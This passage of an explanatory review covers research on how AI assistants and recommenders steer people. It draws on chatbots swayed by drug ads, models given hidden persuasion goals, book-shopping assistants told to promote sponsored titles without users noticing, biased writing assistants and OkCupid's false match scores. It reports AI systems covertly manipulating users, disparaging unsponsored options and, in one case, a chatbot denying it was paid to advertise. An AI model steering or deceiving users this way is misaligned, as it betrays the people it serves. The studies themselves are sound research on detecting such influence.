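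In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The advertisement had this effect even though it was labeled.

Much of the shift was between treatments that were all clinically appropriate. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. That is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence harder to detect. A doctor reviewing the answers one at a time could approve every one and still miss that an advertisement had influenced the choice. The researchers found the effect only because they ran the same cases with and without the advertisement, across 258,559 responses.

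The models' own explanations did little to reveal the advertisement. Only 29.9% of a subset of written answers mentioned it, though Shryock reports that the models repeated its information or claims more often than that. So a patient could mistake a drug company's claim for the assistant's own medical judgment. The study did not measure whether patients or doctors would have acted on the answers.

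The advertisement in this experiment was text in the model's input, and web pages also enter that input when an assistant searches before answering. Website owners have long designed pages to rank well in search engines, and *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* predicts a similar incentive to write for AI models. In the bookshop's case, a publisher could publish many web pages that present the harbour novel as the standard recommendation for people who love the sea. The shop might have no arrangement with the publisher and not know about the pages. A citation would show the reader where a claim came from, but not that someone wrote the page to influence assistants.

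The drug study doesn't show how large this effect would be in a search, because the researchers put one advertisement directly before the question, whereas a search usually returns several pages, which may disagree. But their result makes it unsafe to assume that a model discounts text just because it is recognisably promotional.

Outside influence can also enter through the programs an assistant calls to search catalogues or make bookings for a user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The user may never see these advertisements, only what the agent does after receiving them.

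An operator can also have the model include advertisements in its answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, found that prompting models to do this reduced performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. A drop that small would be very hard for a user to notice, so the general quality of an assistant's answers is a poor guide to whether they contain paid content.

### Advertisements beside the answer in ChatGPT

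In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Labelled advertisements appear below the answers, and OpenAI chooses them partly based on the user's past interactions with advertisements. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages.

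In October 2026, OpenAI described how it chooses the advertisements shown in ChatGPT. A system separate from the one that writes replies turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content), then uses them to look for matching advertisements. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a specially trained language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidate advertisements. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system then runs an auction.

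If that account is complete, the effect in the drug study shouldn't normally occur in ChatGPT, because the advertisement never reaches the model that writes the answer. A user could still bring the advertisement into the conversation by asking about it.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since the US test began in February. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that it reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion by 31 August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture advertisements, which OpenAI planned to test first while ChatGPT generates images for users. At the end of October, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion &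 More* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the standard format had become wider and that multi-image advertisements had opened to all advertisers.

Some of the original limits are narrower than they may sound. In February, OpenAI ruled out advertisements near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. That rule applies to the topic of the conversation rather than the product advertised, so a diet company's ad could presumably appear beside a conversation about recipes. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites results from advertisers including WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose.

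The promise of independence is also limited to ChatGPT's answers. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Unlike an assistant with advertisements beside it, this agent works for the advertiser, so the findings of Wu and colleagues about operators' instructions are relevant again.

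Other companies that build on OpenAI's models make their own choices. In 2024, Tang and colleagues noted that neither OpenAI nor Google forbade the use of its language models for personalised advertising. Both encouraged commercial products built on them. Travel and shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, already recommend products that their operators sell. Wu and colleagues therefore want each company to show that its assistant puts users first, and argue that advertisements in ChatGPT don't justify advertisements elsewhere.

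### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can check whether ChatGPT's advertisements carry labels and where they appear. Researchers can also study who sees them, as *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) does for the free and low-cost plans with a large-scale analysis.

It is much harder to check that the answers are independent. In March, OpenAI reported that the pilot had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. But people have no reason to lose trust over an influence they cannot detect, so one would expect trust to hold steady whether or not OpenAI keeps its promise. OpenAI is also developing evaluations with the advertising-measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS, but these test "brand suitability", or whether an advertisement appears in a setting that suits the advertiser, rather than whether the user got an impartial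 answer.

Because users can opt out of advertisements on the free plan, outside researchers have one possible way to test whether advertising affects the answers. They could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare how often the answers favour advertisers' products. They would need to repeat each question many times, because a language model's answers can vary, and keep the accounts' histories alike.

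Such a test would miss any influence that came through training. If a company trained its model to steer conversations towards topics that attract advertisers, users with and without advertisements would get the same biased answers. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it does this. But keeping the two systems separate when ChatGPT answers cannot rule it out, and outsiders have no version of ChatGPT made by a company without an advertising business to compare it with. Training can also bias answers without any sponsor. One example is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong, which a later section covers.

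### How far a hidden goal moves people

The flight and drug experiments measured what models recommend, not what people do as a result. Besides counting manipulative tactics (see the previous section), Akbulut and colleagues measured how much their model, with its hidden goals, influenced people on policy, investments and supplements, compared with the one-sided information cards. Participants stated a view before and after the chat or the cards. Afterwards they also had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

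The researchers report the results as odds ratios, where 1 would mean that the chat worked no better than the cards. In the investment studies, about 35% of people whose first choice opposed the cards' goal switched sides after reading them (odds of 0.54 to 1). After a chat with the model that had only a hidden goal, about 62% switched (odds of 1.65 to 1). The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or 3.05.

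In each cell below, the first number is for the model given only a hidden goal, and the second is for the model also told to use manipulative tactics.

| Outcome, compared with cards | Public policy | Investments | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.39 / 1.46 | 3.53 / 4.76 | 0.73 / 1.04 |
| Switched sides | 1.83 / 2.10 | 3.05 / 3.44 | 0.79 / 1.42 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.25 / 1.34 | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
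| Gave up or risked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38 / 1.52 | 1.02 / 1.16 |

The chats had the largest effects on investments and the smallest on supplements. They changed stated views more than behaviour. Only the investment chats significantly increased people's willingness to commit money, and only the policy chats significantly increased their willingness to take the free action. On supplements, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened people's preferences significantly less than the cards did.

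The cards explain part of this pattern. In the supplement studies they looked like reviews from a focus group and strengthened the preferences of 58% of the relevant participants, while the investment cards did so for only 17%. After chats with the model that had only a hidden goal, the figures were 50% for supplements and 42% for investments. Strengthening was therefore more common after supplement chats than after investment chats, even though the supplement odds ratio is far lower. For switching sides, the investment figures are higher by both percentage and odds ratio. The ratios measure a chat's effect relative to a particular set of cards, and shouldn't be used as a general ranking of how vulnerable people are in each domain.

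Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and supplement studies, people in India were more likely to act or commit money, although fewer of them strengthened their views. A company that tested its assistant only on Americans could easily misjudge its effects elsewhere.

How often the model used manipulative tactics poorly predicted whether it influenced participants. It often made no significant difference to participants' beliefs or behaviour whether the model was instructed to use such tactics. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign individual tactics at random,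 so these are only correlations. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may have made them mainly when someone was already resisting.

The count of tactics is uncertain because another language model did the counting, and it was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a set of difficult ones. A safety test that searched transcripts for known tactics would therefore miss some manipulation, and it could pass an assistant that changes people's minds very effectively by other means.

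The experiments also kept people from checking what the model told them. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants in the policy studies could not leave the browser window. Real users can look things up, but may not think to if the assistant seems to be on their side. Participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In the investment studies, average agreement was 3.8 out of 5, and it was almost the same whether or not the model was instructed to manipulate them. A book-shopping experiment in the next section tests this perception more directly.

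## Can people tell when a system is steering them?

In an experiment with 2,012 shoppers, most people who talked to a chatbot that was promoting particular books did not notice the promotion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles to receive after the study. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and shoppers unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

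### Five ways to promote a book

Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

- *Search*: an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- *Neutral chat*: an assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book in neutral terms.
- *Persuasive chat*: the same assistant with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- *Labelled chat*: the persuasive assistant again, with a warning beforehand that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
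- *Subtle chat*: an assistant with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The assistants ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the choice of model made no significant difference within any group.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named one sponsored and one unsponsored book scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Detection accuracy is the average of these scores.

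| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had very little effect. The search group's 22.4% was not significantly above chance, so it is unsurprising that hardly anyone in that group detected steering. The neutral chat's 26.8% was above chance but not significantly different from search, which suggests that conversation alone doesn't make people much easier to steer.

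Instructing the assistant to persuade made a large difference to what people chose. In the persuasive chat, 61% picked a sponsored book, about 41 percentage points more than chance would predict, but only 22.3% noticed any bias. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the assistant was promoting, with a score of 80.1%. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly the overall score of 17.9%, which is low mainly because most people noticed nothing. The clues may have been there for anyone who looked, or the assistant may have pushed harder in the conversations where people noticed. The overall score doesn't count missed books against people, so someone who spotted one promoted book and missed three others would still get 100%.

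The subtle assistant was less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as they did with search. Only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias, which was statistically indistinguishable from the share in the search and neutral groups. A seller who wanted to avoid complaints could therefore use a subtle assistant, giving up some sales to make the bias very hard to detect.

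Most surprisingly, only 39.9% of people in the labelled chat said they had noticed bias or steering, although the researchers had warned all of them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the way the assistant argued for them. Some may also have thought that an assistant that labels its promotions isn't biased, in which case 35.1% understates how many people understood the labels. The rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so a modest benefit remains possible. A later section covers other experiments with labels and warnings.

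### Why the persuasion was hard to see

The assistants did much of their persuading by discouraging users from choosing books that weren't sponsored. In the persuasive chat, they added caveats or discouraging remarks to ordinary books far more often than to sponsored ones, a gap of 55 percentage points. Their descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Provably false praise was rare, and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

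Shoppers were also more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had been discouraging about the alternatives. The researchers did not assign sales techniques at random, so this is a correlation, but it is consistent with the low rate of detection. Shoppers can check whether a book won a prize, but they have little reason to question a lukewarm description of a book they then forget. To notice the pattern, they would have to compare the assistant's descriptions with one another or with the publishers' descriptions.

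The subtle assistant treated the two groups of books more evenly. The difference in length fell to 29 words, and the gap in caveats fell to 38 points.

### What people did when they found out

Before learning what the study was about, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again.

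The share of participants who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which was not significant, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, and by about 5 points in each of the other three groups. A 5-point drop is larger than it may sound because only about a third of participants had initially kept their book. In the persuasive chat, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept it, or about one in six, switched to the money, while five people switched the other way. These figures include people who had chosen an ordinary book and so had less reason to reconsider.

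Salvi and colleagues take the result to mean that the assistants mostly produced real conviction, which is plausible, although a dollar is a small incentive to revisit a decision. As the harbour novel case showed, a person can also be content with a book and still object to how she came to choose it. The fall was as large in the labelled group as in the groups without labels, which suggests that people learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

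About three-quarters of these shoppers used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. But they made only one low-stakes choice in one session, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop would probably read reviews. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match sponsored products to people instead of picking the products at random, which could make the promotion more effective and harder to notice.

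### Advertisements in ordinary answers

Tang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, tested whether people notice advertising when they aren't shopping. They told 179 participants that the study was about a chatbot's personality, then had them use the chatbot for tasks such as writing a review, planning an event and drafting a cover letter. One group got ordinary answers. For the other two groups, the chatbot mentioned products wherever they were even remotely relevant, about eight times per conversation. One of these groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advertisement.

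Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of participants shown advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned assumed the chatbot chose them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers seem more credible. About half of the people whose replies carried the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and very few clicked on it. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) also reports that some participants said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

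When people did object, the advertisement was often out of place. A teacher's cover letter included a sentence about making classroom materials on "platforms like Canva", a design tool, and the participant reported it as inappropriate. Another participant, whose story mentioned Marvel, saw no attempt at promotion because the mention was relevant. If people mainly notice irrelevance, better targeting will make advertising harder to detect. The products in this study were chosen at random within each topic, so a commercial system could easily match them better.

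Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and some told it to stop. One asked whether someone was paying it to advertise, and the chatbot answered no. This participant later complained that it had tried to mislead with a "technically true thing". An operator that hides sponsorship in the instructions can also tell the model how to answer such a question, so a denial is weak evidence that there is no sponsorship.

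The study was small, with about 30 people in each of six groups, because the researchers ran every version on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. It also relied on what participants said afterwards. About 35% of all participants thought they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise, but that doesn't show they could.

### Writing assistants with opinions

An assistant can also steer what people think while it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards, often without them noticing. The researchers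 thought the change in opinion was probably temporary but considered the finding important enough to send participants an explanation later, which 1,469 completed.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), found similar results on other issues, such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware both that the suggestions were biased and that the suggestions had influenced them.

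The Transmitter reports that most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This is an imperfect measure of awareness, because someone whose opinion has just moved towards the assistant's position will probably find that position more reasonable. The influence itself may therefore have made the bias harder to see. It might be better to ask participants to judge the suggestions before they start writing, or to ask people who never used the assistant.

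In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately played each session back to the writer and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 earlier sessions from Jakesch's experiment.

The suggestions appeared when writers paused for a second or two, often while they were still working out what to say. People stopped thinking of their own next point and began asking themselves whether they agreed with the assistant's. If they didn't disagree, they often kept the text. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggested criticisms. "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" the participant said. In the logs, people who saw suggestions on a topic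 were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text they had accepted directly.

The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But they were judging whether each suggestion was acceptable, and the bias was in which suggestions appeared. A doctor who reviewed the answers in the drug-advertisement study one by one would have faced the same problem. A few writers did consider the suggestions as a whole, including one who noticed how positive they were and concluded that the assistant was "skewed in its agenda".

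A writer who notices that an assistant's suggestions lean one way can still wrongly believe that they did not influence her. Williams-Ceci and colleagues detected the effect by comparing groups of people, but no participant could see what she would have written or believed without the assistant.

### Knowing that a feed is filtered

People can't suspect that a feed is steering them unless they know that something is choosing what they see. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015) and found that 62.5% did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. The researchers then showed participants the posts that the software had left out. Some participants had previously attributed the missing posts to their friends' decisions or habits, so a person could conclude that a friend was drifting away when Facebook had ranked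 the friend's posts too low.

Later surveys suggest that the gap has not closed entirely, although they asked different questions. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Gran, Booth and Bucher found in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2020) that 61% of Norwegians reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Neither figure measures how many people today would be surprised to learn that a feed is filtered, which is probably fewer than in 2015. But people who know that software ranks their feed may still not know whether it promoted a particular post, or why.

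Many of Eslami's participants were surprised or angry when they first learned about the filtering. But two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before, so their satisfaction did not indicate whether they knew about the filter.

### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Good recommendations are weak evidence that an assistant is unbiased, because a sponsor's product is often good too. If the bookshop's assistant keeps recommending books that our reader enjoys, she may conclude that it is working for her, even if it is favouring a sponsor's books.

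Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest advice satisfies her 80% of the time and steered advice 75% of the time. She begins with no idea which kind she is getting, so she gives each a probability of 50%. Then she enjoys a book. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence:

P(honest | satisfied) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.52

One good experience has moved her from 50% to about 52%. If she enjoys ten books in a row, the calculation becomes:

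P(honest | ten satisfied) = 0.80¹⁰ / (0.80¹⁰ + 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.66

Ten successes without a failure would still leave a one-in-three chance that the advice was steered, and even an honest assistant would produce such a run only about 11% of the time. A more typical result from honest advice is eight good books and two bad ones. That would put her back at about 52% confidence that the assistant is honest, because each disappointment lowers her confidence more than each success raises it. On average, she would need roughly 420 recommendations from an honest assistant to become 95% sure of its honesty, which would take eight years at one book a week.

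The example makes the reader's task easier by assuming she knows the two rates. It also assumes that steered advice satisfies people less, which may not be true. In the book-shopping experiment, average satisfaction with the session was 4.19 out of 5 in the neutral chat and 4.16 in the persuasive one, a difference well within the margin of error. People's confidence that their book suited them did not differ significantly between any of the groups. If steered and neutral advice satisfy people equally, even many good experiences won't help the reader tell which she is getting.

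Satisfaction ratings could even favour the version that steers people. In the Michigan study, people rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. A company that tested both versions and kept the one with the better ratings would have chosen the one with advertisements. The groups were small and the older model's answers didn't show the same advantage, so this may not be a general pattern. Satisfaction can also be somewhat informative when steering makes the advice noticeably worse. The next section covers people's reactions to falsified ratings.

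To tell whether an assistant is steering them, users would need evidence that is likely to differ between honest and steered advice, such as whether the assistant recommends the same book when nobody is paying for the recommendation.

### Suspecting influence that isn't there

People also make the opposite mistake, taking a suggestion for an ad when it isn't one. Around the start of December 2025, ChatGPT users were annoyed when unrelated conversations included a suggestion to install the app of Peloton, the exercise company. Some of them were paying $200 a month and assumed it was an ad. As TechSpot reports, OpenAI's Daniel McAuley replied that there was "no financial component" and that the suggestion was confusing because it wasn't relevant. By then, one post about it had more than 480,000 views, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Doesn't Have Ads*.

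A similar dispute followed over a message that invited paying users to connect the retailer Target to their accounts. In The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising*, OpenAI's Nick Turley says the company was not running any live ad tests. Some users found this hard to believe because Target was an OpenAI partner. In January 2026, before the advertising test began, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* described "rampant speculation" among users who thought they saw paid placements in ChatGPT's answers.

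If OpenAI's account is correct, these users were wrong about the payment but right that ChatGPT was promoting another company's product for reasons unrelated to what they had asked. This is a false alarm if the question is about payment but not if it is about promotion, and a survey question about "bias" leaves respondents to decide which is meant. Irrelevance again seems to have caused the suspicion, as it exposed the Canva advertisement, but an irrelevant suggestion can mean either that someone paid for it or only that the software works badly.

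Expecting bias may also lead people to perceive it. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), several participants reported biased suggestions from two writing tools in which the researchers found no evidence of bias. The researchers thought this might be partly because many participants worked in related fields and had heard a lot about biased AI. But the researchers relied on their own observations and participants' comments, so they may have missed some bias. One participant got suggestions mostly about academic work, which might well seem biased to anyone who wanted to write about something else.

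Advice on spotting hidden advertising can lead users to miss real advertisements and to suspect honest recommendations. Tang and Shin recommend looking for disclosure text, being more suspicious of new or little-known brands, and watching for odd changes of tone or purpose. A user who judged by how well known the brand was would have missed the advertisements for Coursera and LinkedIn, and would also have suspected an honest assistant that had found our reader an excellent novel from a tiny publisher. A user watching for odd changes of tone or purpose would have been suspicious of the Peloton suggestion.

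A good test has to measure both how often people notice steering when it is present and how often they report it when it is absent. Someone who accuses every chatbot of bias will catch every biased one, but her accusations don't distinguish the biased chatbots from the unbiased ones.

In the book-shopping experiment, 22.3% of people in the persuasive chat reported bias, compared with 10.7% in the neutral chat. The neutral chat's rate is the closest available estimate of false alarms, but it isn't a pure one because every group saw sponsored books. When people in the neutral chat who reported bias named the products they suspected, they were right 37.6% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so many of them were mistaken.

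These two rates imply that noticing bias is some evidence that a shopper is being steered, but noticing nothing is almost no evidence that she isn't. If she is equally likely to be using the neutral or the persuasive assistant, noticing bias raises the probability that she has the persuasive one from 50% to 68%, while noticing nothing lowers it only to 47%. If the alternative to the neutral assistant were the subtle one, noticing bias would raise the probability that she has it to just 58%.

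In the book-shopping experiment, the warning and labels raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. Those people named the right products 87.3% of the time, so they were not just guessing. But everyone who got the warning had an assistant that was promoting products. Also warning people whose assistant promotes nothing could show whether warnings help people tell biased assistants from honest ones or make them distrust both.

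## Does a recommendation report what people want, or make it true?

Users have trouble telling when a system is steering them, and the company that runs it can be mistaken too, because making a recommendation can help it prove right. Suppose the bookshop displays "92% match for you" beside the harbour novel. Our reader expects to like it, so she forgives a slow first chapter, finishes the book and gives it five stars. The shop counts its prediction as a success. Without the number, she might have enjoyed the book just as much or given up on page ten, but the shop can't tell which, because it only has a record of what she did after seeing the number.

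### Prophecies that come true

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief come true. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit. Merton warned of a "reign of error", because anyone who believed the rumour could point to the bank's collapse as proof.

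Merton's main concern was racism. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. With few other jobs open to them, many Black workers then did take jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. The strikebreaking was real, and the unionists thought they were simply going by the facts. The evidence against them was that Black workers virtually stopped breaking strikes in industries where unions had begun to admit them.

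Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must fail to understand that their own belief helped produce the result, a condition he finds implicit in Merton's examples. The bookshop's staff could easily be in this position. They see that readers finish most of the books with high match scores and conclude that the scores are good.

A *self-fulfilling recommendation* is one that proves right partly because the system made it. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, but a match score may be right from the start and still affect what happens. A dating site once tried to measure the size of this effect by lying to its users about their match scores.

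### OkCupid's false match scores

OkCupid asks users questions and calculates a "match percentage" for each pair from their answers. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, reported that this number predicted relationships very well by the company's internal measures. For example, it correlated with how long conversations lasted and whether people exchanged contact details. But users could see the number, and Rudder wondered whether "maybe it works just because we tell people it does".

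OkCupid first took pairs with a real score of 30% and told them it was 90%. They sent more first messages, which was unsurprising, since the site had taught people to look for high scores. The company then checked how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages, its threshold for a real conversation. In a fuller version of the experiment, it took pairs with real scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and displayed one of those three numbers at random. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the rates of reaching four messages for the most extreme combinations:

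| | Shown a 30% match | Shown a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Really a 30% match | 10% | 17% |
| Really a 90% match | 16% | 20% |

Showing a high score instead of a low one added seven percentage points for bad matches and four for good ones. Actually being a good match added six points when the site displayed 30% and three when it displayed 90%. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", and bad matches shown a high score did about as well as good matches shown a low one (17% against 16%). But good matches shown a high score did best, so the formula had captured some real compatibility.

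Before the experiment, OkCupid had only honest scores to go by, so it could have credited its formula with the whole difference between the 10% and the 20%. The results with false scores suggest that displaying the number accounted for between four and seven of those ten points.

Rudder's post doesn't give sample sizes, so these figures could be quite imprecise. *OkCupid Experimented on Users, Then Blogged About It* (Prisco, 2014) reports that Rudder did not immediately respond when ABC News asked how many people took part and for how long. With 100 first messages in each cell of the table, the gap between 10% and 17% could easily be due to chance, but with 500 it probably wouldn't be. Telling 17% from 20% would take about 1,300 messages per cell.

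The rates may also understate the effect of the displayed score. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* describes them as the share of first messages that led to a conversation, but the score also affected who sent a first message. Someone who writes to a supposed 30% match probably has another reason to be interested, such as a shared hobby, which would raise the rates in the left-hand column.

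Exchanging four messages also falls far short of forming a relationship. Wade (2014), in *Does Homogamy Matter*, notes that being a good match did not differ much from merely believing it, "at least, not in the space of four messages". Rudder reports a similar but noisier pattern for exchanges of contact details, and nothing about what happened on dates. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards, which would have made any later effect hard to interpret.

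Users had reason to trust the score. They could read each other's profiles and answers, but the score had usually been informative, so a false 90% could persuade them to give someone a chance.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

A displayed prediction can change the opinions people report about things they already know. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) had people rate films while a recommender system showed its prediction of their ratings. People tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

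Some of them may have changed only the number they entered and not their opinion of the film. A viewer who can't decide between three stars and four might go with the prediction. The system uses these ratings to make predictions for other people, whether or not the viewers' opinions changed. If it displays a film's predicted rating half a star too high, it collects ratings that are too high, then treats them as independent confirmation. Cosley and colleagues point out that this could help anyone who wants to manipulate a recommender. After someone has pushed up a film's predicted rating, honest viewers may help keep it high.

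However, people were less satisfied with systems that showed them inaccurate predictions. In the book-shopping experiment, by contrast, the persuasive assistant's customers were as satisfied as the neutral one's. The difference is probably because people who rate a film have usually seen it and can compare the prediction with their own opinion, whereas the shoppers had not yet read the books. Satisfaction may therefore be a better sign of false predictions about familiar things than of steering towards unfamiliar ones. Even a dissatisfied viewer may still have entered a rating that was too high, and their dissatisfaction doesn't correct the data.

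### Eight histories of the same music chart

It is hard to tell whether a song became popular because of its quality or early luck, since in real life each song has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by creating several histories for the same songs. They built a website, known as Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands, and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, who could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they wanted.

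One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads in this group, because nobody in it could copy anyone else. Other participants could also see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

In every world, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the group without counts. Which songs succeeded also varied between worlds, although each had the same songs and similar listeners. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

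The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts were the only clue to popularity. The second time, songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and success became more unequal and less predictable. A recommender's feed is more like the column. But the column made the top songs both easier to find and more visibly popular, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each mattered.

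People in any one world would have had little reason to suspect that luck had affected which songs succeeded. Salganik and colleagues point out that listeners who can see one another's choices seem to agree more about what is good, so success looks predictable in retrospect. Only someone who could compare the worlds would see that listeners in different worlds had agreed on different songs.

The counts in those worlds were true. Salganik and Watts tested false ones in a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They let a chart build up from real downloads, then reversed the counts for some of the people who arrived afterwards, so that the least downloaded song had the count of the most downloaded, the second-least had the count of the second-most, and so on. From then on, they added real downloads to these false totals.

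For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs gradually recovered, so the chart as a whole did not stay inverted. The inversion still weakened the link between a song's popularity and how much people liked it when they saw no counts, and it led participants to download fewer songs overall.

The best songs probably recovered partly because anyone could find them. The site had only 48 songs, and participants could listen before they downloaded. A good book at the bottom of the ranking would have much less chance of recovering in a bookshop that has a million titles and recommends one at a time.

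### How two equally good books drift apart

A small calculation shows how a recommender can get far more clicks for one book than for another that readers like equally. Suppose the bookshop gets two new sea novels, A and B, and each starts with one click. The shop shows each visitor one of them at random, with probability proportional to each book's clicks so far, and every visitor clicks on the book she sees.

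The first visitor is equally likely to see either book. If she sees A, it then has two clicks to B's one, and the next visitor has a two-in-three chance of seeing A. The chance that A gets both of the first two visitors is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one each. The same thing happens for any number of visitors, n:

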